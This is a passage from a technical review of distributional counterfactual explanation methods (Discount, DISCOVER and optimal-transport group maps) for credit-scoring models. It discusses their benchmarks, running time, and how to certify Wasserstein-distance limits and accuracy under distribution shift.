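Gradient descent may also fail to find the mixture. If the applicants are nearly identical and share one target, their gradients are nearly identical, so they all move together. The problem then behaves like the sine and cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues solved that example by adjusting the weight throughout the run with a damped controller, which recovered the right answer at every constraint level they tested. Discount also adjusts its weight, but the allowed range shrinks until the weight is almost fixed.

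The weighted sum also contains estimated distances, while the tolerances apply to upper limits. Suppose the target is 1 for all 100 applicants. C_y is 0.01 if every output is 0.9, and also if 99 outputs are 1 and one is 0. With α = 0.1 and COLA's default trimming of 15% at each end, the squared version of the limit is 0.01 in the first case and 0 in the second. With a tolerance of 0.005, only the second sample passes, although the output term of J_η is the same for both.

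A more direct approach, the ε-constraint method, is to minimise the input distance among samples that meet the output tolerance. It reaches every efficient trade-off, including those on non-convex parts of the trade-off curve, although the resulting problem can still be hard to solve.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lei You and colleagues also prove a bound on the gradient over the steps 0 to T of a run:

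$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\|\nabla J_{\eta_t}\|\ \le\ K\sqrt{\frac{C_x^{0}+C_y^{0}+\Delta}{T+1}}.$$

C_x⁰ and C_y⁰ are the starting costs, and K depends on how sharply the model's slope can change. Δ is 0 if η comes from a fixed list. For the shrinking range, Δ is (r − l)B/κ, where B is the largest value either cost can take. With a starting range of 0.15 to 1 and κ = 0.05, Δ is 17B. Halving the bound takes about four times as many iterations.

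So at some point in a long run, the gradient is small. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens at the last step, that J_η is near its minimum there, or that either tolerance is met. The gradient can be tiny even before the search has made any progress. Suppose a model has one feature x and the score 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and everyone starts at x = −10 with a target score of 1. The starting scores are about 0.00005, almost as far from the target as possible, but the slope of C_y is only about 0.00009 because the score curve is so flat there.

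The proof for the fixed list also has a gap. It assumes that C_x and C_y both fall while η is constant, but only their weighted sum does. C_x starts near zero and has to rise for the applicants to change. Counting the jumps in J_η when the weight changes repairs the proof. For a list of m weights, these jumps add at most (m − 1)B to the numerator, which makes the constant worse but leaves the rate the same.

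The theorem requires the model's slope to change smoothly. This excludes decision trees and, strictly speaking, networks with the common ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero.

### Choosing the tolerances

COLA recommends setting the tolerances from historical shifts or from what the business can accept. To set U_y, the bank can start with how far the average score may miss its target. The means of two distributions never differ by more than W_2, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows a miss of up to √0.02, or 0.14. If the target average is 0.10, the counterfactual average could be as high as 0.24, which is probably too loose for a lender. In Lei You and colleagues' cardiovascular run, the output tolerance was even looser, between about 0.2 and 0.4.

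A shift of s standard deviations in every feature gives an SW_2² of s², so COLA's default U_x of 0.4 allows a shift of up to 0.63 standard deviations in every feature, or 3.2 in one of 25 features. The bank can compare U_x with past input limits. If the limits between consecutive years ranged from 0.20 to 0.25, then setting U_x = 0.25 requires a population about as close to today's as one year usually is to the next. This comparison requires samples of similar size, because the limits include a margin for sampling error.

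That margin also sets a minimum for both tolerances. If the outputs and the target sample match perfectly and are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the squared output limit is still 0.074 with 100 applicants and α = 0.1. For such a target, meeting a tolerance of 0.02 takes at least 369 applicants, however good the counterfactual is.

On the input side, the margin can be so large that U_x hardly restricts the search. Suppose the outputs are a W_2 of 0.2 from the target and U_y is 0.01, so they have to move by at least 0.1. For a logistic regression with a weight vector of length 1, the inputs then have to move by a W_2 of at least 0.4. With 25 features, shifting every input by the same vector of length 0.4 gives an SW_2² of only 0.0064. But in the earlier example with 1,000 applicants and 50 directions, the limit was 0.18 even for identical samples, so U_x would have to exceed 0.18, about 28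 times the SW_2² of that shift.

Different values of the input tolerance U_x can lead to very different counterfactual populations. Lei You and colleagues ran four searches with the same output tolerance but different input tolerances, allowing only patients' systolic and diastolic blood pressure to change. The four resulting populations had different blood pressures but almost the same distribution of predicted risk. A bank can explore several values of U_x, but if it wants a certificate, it should fix both tolerances before the final search.

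### Discount against three other methods

Lei You and colleagues compared Discount with three earlier methods. DiCE searches for altered versions of each person separately, AReS finds rules for changing subgroups, and GLOBE shifts many people in a common direction. The main data sets were HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit, and COMPAS, which contains criminal records used to predict reoffending.

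For each data set, they trained a neural network, a radial basis function network and a support vector machine. They then sampled people whom the model put in class 0 and set the target to class 1 for everyone. Coverage is the share of altered people whom the model puts in class 1. The results are averages over 10 runs, without error bars. For HELOC with the neural network, they were:

| Method | Coverage | Input distance | AReS cost | Seconds |
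|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 12 |
| GLOBE | 0.962 | 8.521 | 3.346 | 5.3 |
| DiCE | 0.796 | 0.324 | 18.41 | 7,235 |
| Discount | 0.981 | 0.202 | 22.87 | 632 |

AReS stayed close to the original sample because it changed almost nothing. GLOBE reached the target in about five seconds but moved the population more than 40 times as far as Discount did. Compared with DiCE, Discount had a smaller input distance, higher coverage and about a tenth of the running time. But Discount had the highest AReS cost, which counts moves between neighbouring bins of each feature.

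Results were similar for the other models. With the radial basis function network on HELOC, Discount had a coverage of 0.962, while none of the other methods exceeded 0.174. With the support vector machine, GLOBE, DiCE and Discount all had full coverage, with input distances of 13.72, 0.514 and 0.342 respectively. On COMPAS with the neural network, Discount had a coverage of 0.976 and an input distance of 0.130, compared with 0.939 and 0.406 for DiCE.

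Discount minimises the input distance directly, so its lead on that measure is expected. The task is also less distributional when everyone has the same target, because C_y is then the average of each person's squared gap from that target, and nobody's best output depends on anyone else's. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026), which applies optimal transport to causal models, proves a related result for the inputs. If a distribution is confined to a fixed set of permitted points, moving each original point to its nearest permitted one gives a distribution as close as possible to the original in W_2. So if the bank used W_2 and required class 1 for everyone, it could search person by person. The sliced distance complicates this a little, but a fairer test of the distributional approach would use a target that is spread out, such as the Beta distribution in the German Credit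 example. Lei You and colleagues show no comparison with the other methods for that case.

In the cardiovascular example, the input transport plan mostly matched each altered patient with their own original record, but the output plan matched them much less clearly. Small changes in the features had reshuffled the patients' risk ranking. Lei You and colleagues suggest checking a model that shows this pattern, because it may be too sensitive to some features.

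### DISCOVER: searching without gradients

Discount needs the model's gradient, but many banks use ensembles of decision trees. A tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gu and colleagues developed DISCOVER for such models. It keeps the weighted sum, the upper limits and the rule for η, but replaces the gradient step with trial and error:

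1. Give each row a score equal to its contribution to J_η.
2. Select the k rows with the highest scores.
3. Create M candidate samples by making random changes to those rows only.
4. Compute J_η for the current sample and every candidate, and keep the sample with the lowest value.
5. Repeat for T rounds, then check the two upper limits.

The row scores add up exactly to J_η, because each transport cost is a sum over rows. In the toy example, the four applicants initially contribute 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0100 and 0.0225 to C_y. The riskiest applicant accounts for 60% of the total, so with k = 1, DISCOVER would change that applicant first. As the search continues, a row can also get a high score because it has already moved far from its original position.

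DISCOVER changes numerical features at random, drawing directions from a cone around the direction in which the sliced distance to the factual sample falls fastest. It then takes a step of random length, scaled to the feature's range, and moves any invalid value back to the nearest valid one. Computing the cone's central direction doesn't require the model's gradient. But that direction leads back towards the original applicants rather than the target, so progress on the outputs depends on random variation and on choosing the best candidate. In the first round, the current and factual samples are identical, so this direction doesn't exist.

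DISCOVER assigns each value of a categorical feature a fixed random vector. To propose a new value, it takes a step from the current value's vector and draws a category, with higher probability for those whose vectors are near the resulting point. Because the vectors are random, "employed one year" may lie closer to "employed ten years" than to "employed two years". The model and J_η then have to filter out the poor suggestions.

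Because the current sample stays among the candidates, J_η can't rise within a round. It can still rise between rounds when η changes, and the search may never meet the tolerances.

Choosing among candidates by a weighted sum has the usual weakness of weighted sums, and mixing doesn't help here because DISCOVER can choose only from a short list. Suppose three candidates have costs (0.02, 0.30), (0.17, 0.17) and (0.30, 0.02), and the bank wants both costs below 0.2. Only the second qualifies, but no weight selects it. At η = 0.5, for example, its sum is 0.17, while the others have 0.16. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) shows that this is common. When a large number of points are drawn at random from a square, on average no weight selects at least a sixth of the efficient ones. In experiments the share was about 30%. DISCOVER could reduce the problem by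 checking every candidate against the tolerances before ranking them by J_η.

### Where DISCOVER wins and loses

Gu and colleagues tested two differentiable models (a support vector machine and a neural network) and three tree ensembles. Each run started from 50 people. The table gives the average input distance, then the average output distance, both squared.

| Data and models | AReS | GLOBE | DiCE | Discount | DISCOVER |
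|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, differentiable | 0.022 / 0.539 | 20.5 / 0.009 | 0.112 / 0.227 | 0.093 / 0.158 | 0.068 / 0.147 |
| COMPAS, trees | 0.017 / 0.499 | 0.354 / 0.248 | 0.067 / 0.238 | – | 0.059 / 0.141 |
| HELOC, differentiable | 0.001 / 0.296 | 1.60 / 0.117 | 0.022 / 0.164 | 0.120 / 0.138 | 0.014 / 0.190 |
| HELOC, trees | 0.001 / 0.518 | 6.66 / 0.114 | 0.070 / 0.232 | – | 0.051 / 0.160 |
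| German Credit, differentiable | 0.018 / 0.783 | 231 / 0.008 | 0.055 / 0.110 | 0.021 / 0.521 | 0.047 / 0.103 |
| German Credit, trees | 0.003 / 0.668 | 0.030 / 0.361 | 0.012 / 0.364 | – | 0.012 / 0.229 |

For tree ensembles, DISCOVER had a lower output distance than DiCE on all three data sets, with an input distance that was the same or smaller. GLOBE had a lower output distance than DISCOVER on HELOC (0.114 against 0.160), although Gu and colleagues write that DISCOVER had the lowest of all methods in every tree-ensemble case. The 80% confidence intervals for GLOBE's and DISCOVER's output distances overlap, and GLOBE's input distance was 130 times as large.

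With differentiable models, GLOBE had the lowest output distance on every data set, again with very large input distances. DISCOVER's weakest result was on HELOC, where GLOBE, Discount and DiCE all got closer to the target output distribution. AReS hardly changed the inputs there, so its output distance of 0.296 is roughly the starting distance, which DISCOVER reduced by only about a third. On German Credit, Discount's inputs stayed closer to the original population than DISCOVER's, but its outputs were much further from the target.

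Averages over two or three models can hide large differences between them. In a separate comparison on COMPAS with the support vector machine, DISCOVER had a smaller input distance than Discount (0.076 against 0.100) but a larger output distance (0.235 against 0.167). With the neural network, DISCOVER had the larger input distance (0.147 against 0.064) but the smaller output distance (0.099 against 0.160).

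Depending on its settings, the same algorithm can produce very different trade-offs between input and output distance. In Gu and colleagues' tests of DISCOVER's components, the full method had an average output distance of 0.028 on COMPAS and 0.060 on HELOC, far below the values in the table, but its input distances were larger, at 0.113 and 0.096. A more informative comparison would fix U_y and measure how far each method has to move the inputs to meet it. Gu and colleagues do not report the tolerances they used. All six of DISCOVER's average output distances in the table are at least five times COLA's default of 0.02, even before adding a margin for sampling error.

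In those tests, the cone reduced the input distance by 20% to 42% across five data sets, compared with unguided changes. The output distance changed little, but it was slightly worse with the cone on three of the five, as expected, since the cone guides changes back toward the original applicants.

Changing more rows at once often made the result worse. For German Credit with the XGBoost tree ensemble, raising k from 3 to 20 increased the input distance from 0.086 to 0.253 and the output distance from 0.003 to 0.081. A candidate that changes many rows combines good and bad changes, which DISCOVER has to accept or reject together.

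### Running time

DISCOVER spends most of its time evaluating J_η. For n people, d features and N directions, one evaluation takes about

$$E=N(nd+n\log n)+n\,c_b+n\log n$$

steps, where c_b is the cost of one model call. Each round evaluates the current sample and M candidates, so T rounds take about T(M + 1)E steps.

For 1,000 applicants, 25 features and 100 directions, computing the input distance once takes about 3.5 million steps, as counted earlier. With 100 rounds and 20 candidates per round, the search needs 2,100 evaluations, or 7.4 billion steps for the inputs, which take about seven seconds at a billion steps a second. The search also needs 2.1 million model calls, which would take almost six hours at 10 milliseconds each. If k is 50, storing earlier outputs reduces this to about 101,000 calls, which take 17 minutes.

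Gu and colleagues measured the running time on COMPAS with LightGBM, another ensemble of trees. If all other settings stay fixed, E grows no faster than n log n. The predictions below start from the time for 25 people.

| People | Measured seconds | Predicted by n log n |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| 50 | 61.5 | 85 |
| 100 | 146.1 | 199 |
| 200 | 499.3 | 458 |

The n log n formula roughly matches the growth in running time over the full range of population sizes, but not within it. From 100 to 200 people, the time grew by a factor of 3.4, while the formula predicts 2.3. A fixed 27 seconds plus 0.0118·n² seconds fits better, giving 57 seconds for 50 people and 145 for 100. The time may grow this way because the program stores each transport plan as a full n × n table, although sorting makes that unnecessary.

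If the search time grows like n log n, extrapolating from 200 people gives about 54 minutes for 1,000 applicants and about six days for 100,000. If it follows the quadratic fit, the estimates are 3.3 hours and almost four years. A bank with 100,000 records would have to search on a subsample or use a more efficient program.

The other settings had less effect. Running sixteen times as many trials took only 2.9 times as long (74.4 seconds instead of 25.8), because about 23 seconds of each run didn't depend on the number of trials. Raising k from 1 to 10 added 17% to the running time.

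## Whether a certificate holds for a population found by search

The quantile-band limit assumes that the bank's records are independent draws from a population that does not depend on those records. Discount and DISCOVER break this assumption because they keep altering the same n rows until the limits computed from those rows fall within the tolerances.

The altered rows are also no longer independent. Suppose the target gives half the population a score of 0 and the other half 1. The output plan moves the higher-scoring half of the sample towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so each applicant's new score depends on everyone else's. A successful search with 100 rows ends with exactly 50 ones. In an independent sample of 100 from the target population, the number of ones would vary, typically between 45 and 55, and the band's width allows for this variation.

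### Picking the best of K candidates

A simple calculation shows how far selection can lower the limit. Suppose the target is a score of 1 for everyone, and the bank compares K fixed rules for altering applicants. Under each rule, half the population scores 1 and the other half scores 0, with the halves chosen independently for each rule. The W_1 distance between each rule's scores and the target is then 0.5.

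The bank tries all the rules on the same 100 applicants. With a known target and α = 0.1, the upper limit for one rule is the share of the sample that scores 0, plus 0.122. It is too low only if at most 37 of the 100 applicants score 0, which has a probability of 0.6%. If the bank reports only the lowest of the K limits, the results are:

| Rules tried | Average lowest limit | Chance that it is below 0.5 |
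|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 99.8% |

The limit for a single rule is cautious in this example, because it is allowed to fail 10% of the time but fails only 0.6%. With about 18 rules, the failure rate reaches the allowed 10%.

Real candidates overlap, as DISCOVER's do within each round, so the error grows more slowly as candidates are added. But a search can also fit each row separately, which no fixed rule can do. With 100 applicants and 25 features, Discount has 2,500 numbers to adjust. If it brings every score to 1, the limit is 0.122 whatever population the applicants came from. But if that population is large, everyone in it originally scored 0, and the bank alters only these 100 people, the population's distance from the target is still almost 1.

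### Which population the altered rows stand for

The altered rows may be the whole population. For example, a lender with 100 business customers may want to know only how those 100 would have to change. The outputs then have no sampling error, and their distance from a known target is exact. In the earlier German Credit example, all 100 outputs equalled the target of 0.1, so W_2² is 0, and the lender doesn't need the upper limit of 0.11, which allows for sampling error. The input distance is also exact, apart from the error from using finitely many directions.

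If the rows represent a wider population, we need a rule for how its other members would change. Discount and DISCOVER return a table of altered rows, without a rule for altering any others. Cao and colleagues note that nobody observes the counterfactual population, but suggest that one can sample from it. Drawing from the altered rows with replacement only reproduces those rows, so the population is still the table, and distances computed from it are still exact.

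The bank could also treat the search as the rule and run it on every new batch of 100 applicants. Each run would then be one observation of how well the search works. If 29 independent batches (2,900 applicants) all ended within the tolerance, the bank could conclude with 90% confidence that at least 92% of future batches would too.

### Certifying a rule on applicants the search has not seen

A more economical approach is to learn a map T that turns any applicant x into an altered applicant T(x), and to certify it on new data:

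1. Split the applicants at random into two halves.
2. Find T on the first half, with any search and any number of attempts.
3. Freeze T, the tolerances and the error level.
4. Apply T to the second half and run the model on the results.
5. Compute the limits from these rows alone, and certify T if they are within the tolerances.

Given the first half, T is a fixed function, so the altered applicants in the second half are independent draws from T#P, where P is the factual population, and their scores are independent draws from b#(T#P). The limit fails with probability at most α whatever the first half contains, so it fails with probability at most α overall. This holds even if the search doesn't converge, since a poor T only produces a large limit.

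The second half must not include records that helped train the model. The bank can use the same target sample to guide the search and to compute the limit if that sample is independent of the second half, because the search doesn't alter the population the sample came from.

Existing searches can supply T. For example, the bank can run DISCOVER on the first half, then give each new applicant the same change as the most similar applicant in that half.

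Having a map also makes the input side easier. Pairing each x with T(x) is a valid transport plan, so

$$W_2^2(P,\,T\#P)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,|T(X)-X|^2.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary average, which the bank can estimate without any projections. If T moves nobody by more than D, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with probability at least 1 − α the true average exceeds the average over m held-out applicants by at most D²√(log(1/α)/(2m)). With D = 1, m = 500 and α = 0.05, this allowance is 0.055. Adding it to the held-out average gives a usable upper limit on the full W_2² in 25 dimensions, which two unpaired samples can't provide. Dividing that limit by 25 gives one on SW_2², with an allowance of only 0.002.

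If T shifts everyone by the same vector, the input distance has no sampling error, whereas the quantile bands gave a limit of 0.18 on the trimmed SW_2² even for two identical samples of 1,000.

### The price of a valid limit

Holding out half of 1,000 applicants raises the margin on the outputs' W_1 from 0.039 to 0.055, for a known target and α = 0.1. If the bank has K candidate maps that it fixed before seeing the data, it can instead test them all on the full sample and replace α by α/K:

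$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With K = 100 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.062. Restoring it to 0.039 would require about 2,540 applicants. Splitting the sample gives a smaller margin than this correction when K exceeds 2/α, which is 20 here. In the example with 100 applicants and 100 rules, the correction raises the margin from 0.122 to 0.195 and lowers the chance of a false limit from 45% to 0.4%.

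K has to count every candidate the search could have chosen, including those it never tried. A map with 26 adjustable numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10⁷⁸ versions. The formula still works, but the margin for 1,000 applicants is 0.30, more than five times the margin from holding out half of them.

The bank can use the held-out half for one attempt. If T fails and the bank studies the failures to improve it, the held-out half becomes part of the search. The bank can plan for five attempts, for example, by testing each at level α/5, provided that it learns only whether each map passed. With 500 held-out applicants, the margin is then 0.068.

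Even a valid procedure run at α = 0.1 doesn't guarantee that 90% of the certificates it produces are true. Suppose 100 branches each test one map at this level. Five maps are well within the tolerance and pass, and the other 95 are just outside it. Up to 10% of those 95 could pass by chance, so as many as two thirds of the certificates could be false.

### Maps for whole groups

Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations*, developed a way to learn such maps by minimizing the average squared displacement under two constraints. The map must bring every member of a group into the wanted class with at least a chosen predicted probability, and the distance between any two members must shrink or grow by no more than a factor c. Without a limit on shrinking, the map with the smallest average squared displacement might send many people to nearly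 the same point.

Their basic maps have the form T(x) = Ax + b. With 25 features, a symmetric matrix A and the vector b together have 350 free parameters. A diagonal A reduces this to 50, and a map that rescales every feature by the same factor and then shifts the group has 26. Changing 100 applicants separately takes 2,500 parameters. If A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, pairing x with T(x) is the optimal plan, so the average squared displacement equals W_2² instead of only bounding it.

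For a linear classifier, fitting these maps is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. Altering people separately under the same distance limits is nonconvex, because averaging two valid solutions can break a limit. For example, if two people must stay a distance r apart, the first can be on the left or on the right, but averaging these two solutions puts both people in the same place. In the experiments, a solver for this nonconvex problem failed to converge in about 35% of cases.

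Valero-Leal and colleagues tested the maps on people they had not used for fitting. They trained logistic regressions on 80% of each of 15 data sets and formed 300 groups of at most 200 people from the remaining records. For each group, they fitted a map to 90% of the members and applied it to the other 10%, repeating this ten times so that each member was held out once. They measured validity as the share of held-out people whose predicted probability of the wanted class exceeded 0.8. Methods that alter each person separately can't be tested this way because they have no rule for new people, so their perfect validity was measured on the same people whose changes they optimised.

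The map that only rescales and shifts the group had a validity close to 1 for every c from 1.01 to 5, but also the highest transport cost. The more flexible maps stayed within 1.7 times the lowest W_2 in 90% of the experiments, but fewer newcomers reached the required probability. Validity was generally higher when the distance limits were tighter. Valero-Leal and colleagues attribute this to many points ending up further from the decision boundary.

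Simple maps carry over well to new people. Suppose the map shifts everyone by the same amount and the classifier is linear. The smallest shift that works for the whole group moves it just far enough for its worst-placed member to succeed. A newcomer then fails only if they start in a worse position than all n people used for fitting, which has probability 1/(n + 1), or 0.6% for n = 180. A flexible map can leave many members exactly at the required level, so a newcomer can fall short in more ways.

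These results are encouraging, but they are not certificates, and Valero-Leal and colleagues plot validity without confidence limits. A tenth of a group of 200 is 20 people, and if all 20 succeed, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of such newcomers would. With 500 successes out of 500, the figure is 99.4%. The ten repetitions also test ten slightly different maps, so their average describes the fitting method better than it describes any one map. The clustering came before the split, so the newcomers helped define the groups. A bank that wants a certificate should define the group and fit the map using only the first half of its data.

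### Whether anyone has measured the failure rate

Neither Cao and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report how often their upper limits fall below the true distance. The "coverage" in Cao and colleagues' results is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence interval. Gu and colleagues give intervals across models and random seeds, but these describe how much the measured distances vary between runs.

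A direct test would treat a large data set, such as the 1.1 million Lending Club loans, as the population. A researcher would draw 1,000 loans, run the search, compute the limit, and compare it with the actual distance over all the loans. Repeating this 1,000 times would measure a failure rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. Both teams have published their code, but somebody would first have to extend it to produce a map, because a table of altered rows doesn't define a population distance to compare with the limit.

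The published experiments are also too small to hold out data for certification. Gu and colleagues used 50 people in each run, and holding out 25 of them would give a margin of 0.24 on the outputs' W_1, even with a known target. Holding out 50 people from Cao and colleagues' samples of 100 would give a margin of 0.17.

### A certified population can be out of reach

An altered population may be impossible to produce even when the limit on the two distances is valid. Valero-Leal and colleagues illustrate their method by looking for changes that would make a model classify cheap Californian houses as expensive. One of the main changes is in latitude, which they describe as a notable push to the south. This change is informative about the model, but owners can't make it because they can't move their houses.

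Some impossible changes are easy to rule out. DISCOVER can forbid particular changes of category and values outside a feature's valid range. A map of the form Ax + b has no such limits, so if it lowers every debt-to-income ratio by 0.3, someone with a ratio of 0.1 ends up at −0.2. The bank can reset such values to the nearest permitted one. If the bank includes this step in T before freezing T, the certificate covers the corrected population.

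Crowding is harder to rule out. Valero-Leal and colleagues give the example of directing every house buyer to the nearest affordable house when there are too few such houses. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) warns more generally that individual advice can create new competition and unanticipated costs when many people follow it. The limit on shrinking distances helps only a little in high dimensions, because it allows the density of people around a point to rise by a factor of up to c^d, which is about 25,000 for c = 1.5 and 25 features. If the bank knows how many places each destination has, it can add these limits to the transport problem as upper bounds on the plan's column totals.

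The certificate also concerns the model's response, which may differ from what would happen in the world. In the German Credit example, larger loans lowered the predicted risk of younger customers because of a misleading pattern in the training data. A map that gave these customers larger loans could pass every test above without making anyone more likely to repay. Larger loans would also raise the customers' monthly payments, so their actual features might differ from those T assigned to them.

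Predicting such knock-on effects requires a causal model, which *Transport-Based Counterfactual Models* describes as unknown and hard to discover in practice. The paper proposes transport plans between observed populations as a feasible substitute and shows how they relate to causal counterfactuals. The plans and the counterfactuals can differ for individuals, because optimal transport finds the smallest changes that turn one population into the other, and an intervention may cause different changes.

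The bank can avoid relying on a causal model by running a pilot. It makes the proposed change for a random sample of applicants, then records their features and scores. If the applicants don't affect one another, these records are independent draws from the population the change produces, and the quantile bands apply to them directly. With 500 people, the margin on the outputs' W_1 is again 0.055 for a known target. Repayment data from the same people would show whether their risk had fallen. A small pilot could still miss crowding that appears only when everyone takes part.

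## What a bounded distance implies for accuracy, coverage and fairness

A bank that has certified a small distance between two populations usually wants to know more, such as whether its model is still accurate or still treats groups of applicants alike. The distance bounds such properties only under extra assumptions. These bounds are often too loose to use, and some require the same repayment data that would let the bank measure accuracy directly.

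### From a distance to a change in average loss

Let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on a case z. If ℓ is L-Lipschitz, the average loss in two populations satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell-\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\big|\ \le\ L\cdot W_1(P,Q).$$

The proof is the same as for the earlier inequality on outputs. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, no smaller multiple of W_1 works for every L-Lipschitz loss.

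For one particular loss, though, the bound from L can be far too loose. Suppose the loss depends on a single feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 up to 0.50, rises linearly to 1 at 0.52, and stays there, so L = 50. With a W_1 of 0.05, the bound on the change in average loss is 2.5, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. To limit the change to 0.02, the bank would need a W_1 of at most 0.0004. Even for a single score between 0 and 1, it would need about 46 million applicants a year to make the sampling margin alone that small.

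The bound is so loose because it treats all the movement as if it took place on the steep stretch, where only 2% of applicants are. The most harmful change actually moves the applicants just below 0.52 up to 0.52, nearest first. Moving a share s of them costs s²/2, so a W_1 of 0.05 is enough for 32% of applicants, and the average loss rises from 0.49 to 0.80. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use a general formula for such worst cases:

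$$\max_{W_1(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\ =\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\max_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda|z-z'|\big]\Big\}.$$

Here λ is a penalty per unit of movement. In the example, the best value of λ is about 3.2, not 50. The bank can estimate the right-hand side from a sample, but for a neural network the inner maximum may be hard to find.

*Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) derives first-order formulas for the worst case under small shifts. If the shift is at most δ in W_2, the worst-case average loss rises by about δ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss. In the example, that slope is 50·√0.02 = 7.1. The approximation gets worse as δ grows. At δ = 0.05 it gives a rise of 0.35, while the true maximum is 0.19.

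### Shifts that change the labels

A loss depends on the outcome as well as the features, so P and Q must be joint distributions of both. In the earlier case where the default rate among identical applicants doubled from 20% to 40%, the input distance was zero, but the joint W_1 is 0.2 if the two outcomes are a distance of 1 apart.

With that cost added to the distance between features, the squared error (b(x) − y)² has a Lipschitz constant of 1 or twice the predictor's own constant, whichever is larger. For a logistic regression whose weight vector has length 1, it is 1. The default rate in the Lending Club data fell from 23.12% in 2017 to 15.75% in 2018. This drop alone makes the joint W_1, and therefore the bound on the change in squared error, at least 0.074. That is large compared with 0.178, the squared error of forecasting 23.12% for every 2017 loan.

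To go back to using the input distance, the bank has to assume that the relation between features and default stays the same and that there is a limit to how sharply the default rate changes from one set of features to another.

### Two earlier certificates of accuracy

Like a decision tree's score, a yes-or-no decision has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, avoided this problem by adding random noise to each input before passing it to the model. Two nearby inputs then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs, so the model's chance of being right can't differ much between them. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the difference is at most ψ(r) = erf(r/(2√2σ)) for inputs a distance r apart. Because ψ is concave, averaging over the optimal transport plan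 extends the bound to whole populations, so accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε) if W_1 is at most ε.

The noise also reduces accuracy. Suppose an applicant defaults exactly when a standard normal feature is positive, and the model predicts this perfectly. Suppose also that the features may shift by a W_1 distance of 0.05 while the outcomes stay the same.

| Noise σ | Accuracy before the shift | Largest possible drop | Guaranteed accuracy |
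|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 20 points | 77% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 8 points | 84% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 4 points | 81% |
| 1 | 75% | 2 points | 73% |

Without noise, the same shift could push the 28% of applicants nearest the threshold across it and lower accuracy from 100% to 72%. Moderate noise therefore improves the guarantee. But a lender might struggle to defend a model that can approve an applicant on one run and reject them on the next.

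The bank has to estimate only the noisy model's accuracy on labelled data, which takes little computation. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, and the computation took about 25 seconds per image model. With 1,000 labelled applicants, the sampling margin would be about three percentage points. But the bank must also supply ε, and it cannot obtain an upper limit on W_1 in 25 dimensions, for the reasons given earlier. Kumar and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by studying shifts with a few known parameters, such as changes in the colour balance of a photograph. They also set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, which makes the 2017 and 2018 loans infinitely far apart because their default rates differ.

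Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, had replaced the Wasserstein distance altogether. They used the Hellinger distance H, which measures how much two densities p and q overlap: H² = 1 − ∫√(pq). If a model's error rate is e and the new population is within H ≤ ρ, the new error rate is at most

$$e+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{(2-\rho^2)\,e(1-e)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e),$$

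provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The model can be anything, including an ensemble of trees. With e = 10% and ρ = 0.1, which corresponds to a shift of 0.28 standard deviations in one normal feature, the limit is 20%.

If only the share of defaulters changes, and the features within each class keep their distribution, the Hellinger distance H depends only on the two default rates. For the Lending Club years it is 0.066, and the Hellinger limit for a model with a 10% error rate in 2017 is then 16.3% in 2018. Under the same assumption, the bank can instead reweight the model's error rates on the two classes, and any pair of rates consistent with 10% in 2017 gives at most 11.0% in 2018. The Hellinger limit is higher because it also covers every other kind of shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

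In a synthetic comparison, Weber and colleagues shifted a mixture of Gaussians by a fixed vector and certified small neural networks of varying width and depth. Two older Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks grew, and one quickly became vacuous. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed, since it depends only on the mean and variance of the loss. The exact size of each shift was known in this test, but with real data the bank would have to estimate the Hellinger distance H, which Weber and colleagues describe as largely an open problem. H also reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two populations don't overlap, however close they are. For example, if every score moves from 0.5 to 0.5001, H is 1 even though W_1 is only 0.0001.

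Both certificates therefore require the bank to supply the size of the shift. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same ideas to prediction intervals and to differences between groups, and tried to estimate more of the bound from data.

### Lost coverage in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into an interval. Suppose a bank's model h predicts how much each defaulted loan will cost. The bank computes the model's absolute errors on 1,000 past defaults and takes the 901st smallest as τ. If the next default comes from the same population, the interval h(x) ± τ contains the true cost with at least 90% probability.

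If the population has changed, the coverage can differ from 90%. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the gap by the distance between the old and new distributions of errors:

$$\text{coverage gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,f_{\max}\,W_1},$$

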